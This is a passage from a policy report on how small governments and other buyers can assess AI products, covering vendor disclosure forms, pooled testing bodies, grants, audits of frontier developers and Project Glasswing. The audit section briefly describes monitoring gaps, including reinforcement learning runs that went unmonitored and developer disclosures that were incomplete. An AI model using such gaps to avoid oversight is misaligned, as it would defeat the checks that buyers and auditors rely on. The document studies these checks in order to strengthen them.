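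The best evidence on vendors concerns the coalition's AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions about how a product works, what data it was trained on and how well it performs. More than 300 public bodies use it. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues scored 39 completed FactSheets from 1 to 3 on several topics and interviewed 19 people at vendors and agencies (*Disclosure or Marketing?*, 2026).

Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 got full marks for this. On training data, 22 got the lowest mark, with answers such as "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one gave no performance results, though 18 of those named a measure, such as accuracy. One vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which a buyer can't interpret without knowing what the test contained. None reported results on public test data, so a city couldn't compare two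 products.

Some vendors treated the form as an advertisement. They also had better reasons for saying little, since an agency may have to release the form under public records law, where a competitor could read it, and many vendors build on another company's model and don't know what went into it. The coalition mainly checks that a FactSheet is complete. It leaves each agency to judge the quality of the answers, which many agencies couldn't do in the first place.

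Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the FactSheet can't replace an evaluation, but they think it helps start a conversation. One agency employee described a vendor that answered more openly because it trusted the agency not to use its answers against it. The researchers volunteered in the coalition during the study, which may have made them sympathetic, though the scores they gave were low. They measured how much vendors disclosed, but did not check whether the answers were true or changed what any city bought.

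The coalition could learn more from vendors by asking for test scores and less prose. It could publish a standard set of test cases for each common kind of product. Vendors could still cheat by tuning their products to the test, so someone would need to keep some of the cases secret. A vendor can ignore San José, but it would find it harder to ignore 900 agencies that jointly refused to buy without a score, which they have not yet threatened to do.

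### A central body for English councils

England has 317 councils, and many of them send the same vendors the same questions. In evidence to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, the Local Government Association and four other bodies complained that this wastes councils' and small suppliers' time. They asked for a Local Government Centre for Digital Technology, which would study the market, negotiate on behalf of many councils and help them buy together. They also wanted places to test riskier uses of AI, such as in adult social care, under a regulator's supervision.

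The association's survey suggests that councils would find such a centre useful. Of the councils that responded, 71 percent said they were not very ready or not at all ready in workforce skills. Only 30 percent had a policy or contract clause requiring suppliers to declare their use of AI. The association warns that a small council that can't manage a risky use of AI properly may have to go without it. That would be a loss if the product worked, and a central test could show whether it did.

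The councils also want mandatory outside checks on AI products, so that buyers don't depend on what vendors say about themselves. They acknowledge that Britain has too few AI auditors for this. A centre could make better use of them, because an auditor who spends a month on one widely used product helps every council that buys it. But the centre would have to publish what it tested. Ada Lovelace Institute researchers found that English buyers already have central lists of approved suppliers but can't tell what the approval means.

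Large governments have also been slow to pool what they know. American federal agencies more than doubled their reported use of AI between 2023 and 2024. *Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned to Improve Future Procurements* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, urged them to learn from their purchases. Federal agencies can evaluate AI on a shared government site. It was free when it launched in 2025, but GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* reports that agencies will have to pay for it. A fee could discourage the agencies with the smallest budgets, which probably need the site most.

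### Grants for staff and training

An agency needs staff who can make use of advice and templates. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Grant Program to Enhance State and Local Government AI Capacity* proposes that Congress spend $55 million over three years on ten state pilots of up to $5 million each, plus administration. Each state would build a working AI application, such as one that helps maintain wastewater plants, and report on the risks it found and what it did about them. States could spend the money on training and on hiring AI specialists. They would meet twice a year and publish their tools and templates so other states could copy them.

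The last condition could lower the cost to $1.1 million per state, if the other 40 states reused the work. But the pilots would cover only cybersecurity, energy use and data privacy, so a state could complete a pilot of a chatbot that handles patients' records without measuring how often it gives wrong answers. Adding inaccuracy as a fourth risk would be an easy improvement.

The proposal is modeled on the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, which Congress created in 2021 with $1 billion over four years. States had to pass at least 80 percent of the money to local governments. GAO's *DHS Implemented a Grant Program* (2025) found that by August 2024 about $172 million had gone to 839 projects in 33 states and territories, or about $205,000 each. The projects included 187 equipment upgrades, 94 risk assessments and 69 training schemes.

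GAO closely examined 14 applications, two from each of seven states and territories, and found that officials had followed the law in awarding the money. For example, officials used a checklist to confirm that each state's security plan contained 16 required elements. These checks help protect against waste, but they don't show whether recipients became harder to hack.

An evaluation of the programme's results was still being prepared in mid-2026, more than four years after the programme began. *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice from CISA, the cybersecurity agency that helps run the grants, describes the plan. In each of the 55 participating states and territories, the technology or security chief will fill in a one-hour online survey, and researchers will also interview federal staff. The researchers want to learn which projects reduced threats most and whether training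 led to fewer incidents.

A survey is a weak way to answer those questions because the respondents ran the projects and have good reason to want more money. A state that bought better monitoring may also report more incidents because it can now detect them. Comparing towns that got help early with similar towns that got it later would be more convincing, especially if outsiders tested the defences of both groups.

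Meanwhile the programme expired. StateScoop (2026) reports that state officials asked a House subcommittee to renew it in May. SC Media's *State and local governments request $300 million for cybersecurity grants* (2026) reports that local government associations asked for $300 million a year in June, and StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026) reports that officials from Florida, New York and Tennessee were still asking in November. The federal government had also ended its agreement with the Center for Internet Security, which runs a shared centre that warns states and towns about attacks. GovTech's *Senate Bill Would Restore Federal Funding for MS-ISAC* (2026) describes a bill to restore the money.

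Some states told GAO that they would continue their projects with other funds. A town without other funds may have to let a specialist go just as that person has learned the job, so a small ten-year grant could do more good than a large three-year one.

### Help for importing states

In February 2026 Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and universities, published five strategies for developing countries that want to check AI for themselves. Dias, in *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, based them partly on interviews with 20 practitioners in Asia, Latin America and Africa:

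1. Decide what to check, starting from a national assessment of AI risks.
2. Choose methods that suit the country, such as evaluations, audits or certificates.
3. Pay for skills, equipment and public understanding of AI.
4. Set criteria through a mix of laws, norms and technical standards.
5. Work with other countries to share knowledge and costs.

These are sensible but general, and a health ministry with no AI engineers would still have to decide which to pay for first. Dias is more useful on why a country can't simply borrow another's tests. A common English-language test for bias covers race, religion, disability and several other traits, but not caste. Evaluators in India had to review its questions by hand, change or replace many of them, have people check that they made sense locally, translate them into seven languages and check the translations. They also needed new measures before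 they could begin testing.

Having to adapt tests reduces the savings from sharing them. If adapting a test costs each country as much as the original test did, sharing the original can save them almost half the total at best, compared with about 95 percent in the example of the American towns. Neighbours could save more by sharing adaptations too. For example, some of the Indian questions about caste might work in Nepal.

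Governments with their own testing institutes have formed an international network, which began in November 2024 with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, India, Brazil and every African country except Kenya were outside it. Countries outside the network can read what its members publish, including the American and British tests of Chinese open models, but they have no say in what the institutes test. An institute in London, for example, has little reason to check whether a model gives safe medical advice in Amharic.

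Money is the other obstacle. In February 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a global fund of $3 billion to build AI capacity in developing countries. That was a target, which governments would have to pay for. Split equally among about 150 countries, it would give each about $20 million, which would have to cover skills, data and computing power as well as any testing.

### Auditing the developer once

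Thousands of recipients depend on the same few developers, so an independent audit of a developer could spare each recipient some work. Investors similarly rely on financial auditors instead of inspecting a company's accounts themselves.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for such audits, which differ in how much the auditor can see and how much it has to take on trust.

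| Level | What a buyer could conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A particular system has certain properties, if the developer's information is right | The best current practice |
| 2 | The developer's wider safety claims hold up against more of its private records | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | The same, with fewer assumptions and a fuller look at the company | Not yet feasible |
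| 4 | The developer has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

A buyer who sees that a model has "passed an audit" should therefore ask at which level. Even in a good audit at the first level, the developer may have withheld something. This matters in practice, since METR changed its view of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing examples that the company had left out of its public report.

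Audits can lead developers to change their practices, as when OpenAI extended its monitoring to the reinforcement learning runs that METR and Redwood had found unmonitored. No town or small firm could have found that gap, however many experts it hired, because OpenAI would not have given it the necessary access.

But such an audit covers only the developer. Draft One runs on a model from OpenAI, and an audit of OpenAI wouldn't examine Axon's software, its default settings or what happens when several people talk at once on a recording. It also wouldn't help the customer of a relay that serves a different model. Brundage and colleagues warn that audit findings can also become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes its systems, so they want auditors to state when their conclusions expire and to monitor the fastest-changing parts continuously.

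A developer that pays for its own audit and can choose the auditor may choose a lenient one, as some companies have for their financial accounts. Brundage and colleagues suggest creating a body to oversee auditors, and also suggest that governments require audits when they buy AI for high-stakes uses. The purchasing requirement would help small buyers without any effort on their part, because a developer that is audited to win a defence contract could also show the results to a school district.

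### Early access for defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had comparable tools. Named partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and JPMorgan Chase, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

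None of the named partners was a small operator such as a rural hospital or a town's water company. This makes sense because hospitals rely on Microsoft to repair Windows, and it can do so for all of them at once. That is the clearest argument for pooling. Keeping the group small also reduces the risk that someone leaks or misuses the model.

However, the hospital benefits only if it installs the repairs, because attackers can use each repair to find the flaw it fixes. A hospital whose computers update automatically is better off under the scheme, but one that takes three months to install an update could be worse off for part of that time. Small operators may therefore need a technician to install updates more than they need access to the model, and the expired cybersecurity grants could pay for one.

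The number of flaws found matters, but it is mostly evidence about the software makers. It would be more useful to know how many small operators had installed the fixes by late August, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights. Hospitals that hadn't installed them by then faced attackers with a model almost as capable as the one that found the flaws.

### Testing whether the help works

One of the coalition's early goals, according to GovAI Coalition's *Committees & Working Groups*, was to help 100 agencies adopt its templates. Counting adoptions is much easier than finding out whether the templates changed anything, since an agency can adopt a policy and still buy the same untested product. The results that matter are cancelled purchases, faults that vendors repaired and wrong reports that supervisors caught.

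Hardly anyone has measured how well shared testing, training and technical help work for small recipients. The clearest cases of outside help finding faults are METR's work at OpenAI and Project Glasswing, both at some of the richest companies in the world. Kuehnert and colleagues measured the quality of vendors' answers, and GAO measured where the money went. Either kind of help may be working well, but neither study could detect that.

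The GovAI Coalition has enough members to run a randomized trial. It could pay for one good test of a product that 200 agencies are thinking of buying and send the results immediately to a random half of them. The other half would get the results six months later, unless the test found something dangerous, in which case every agency should be told immediately. Researchers would then compare how many agencies in each group rejected the product or demanded changes. If 10 percent would do so without the results and 25 percent with them, a trial of that size would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.
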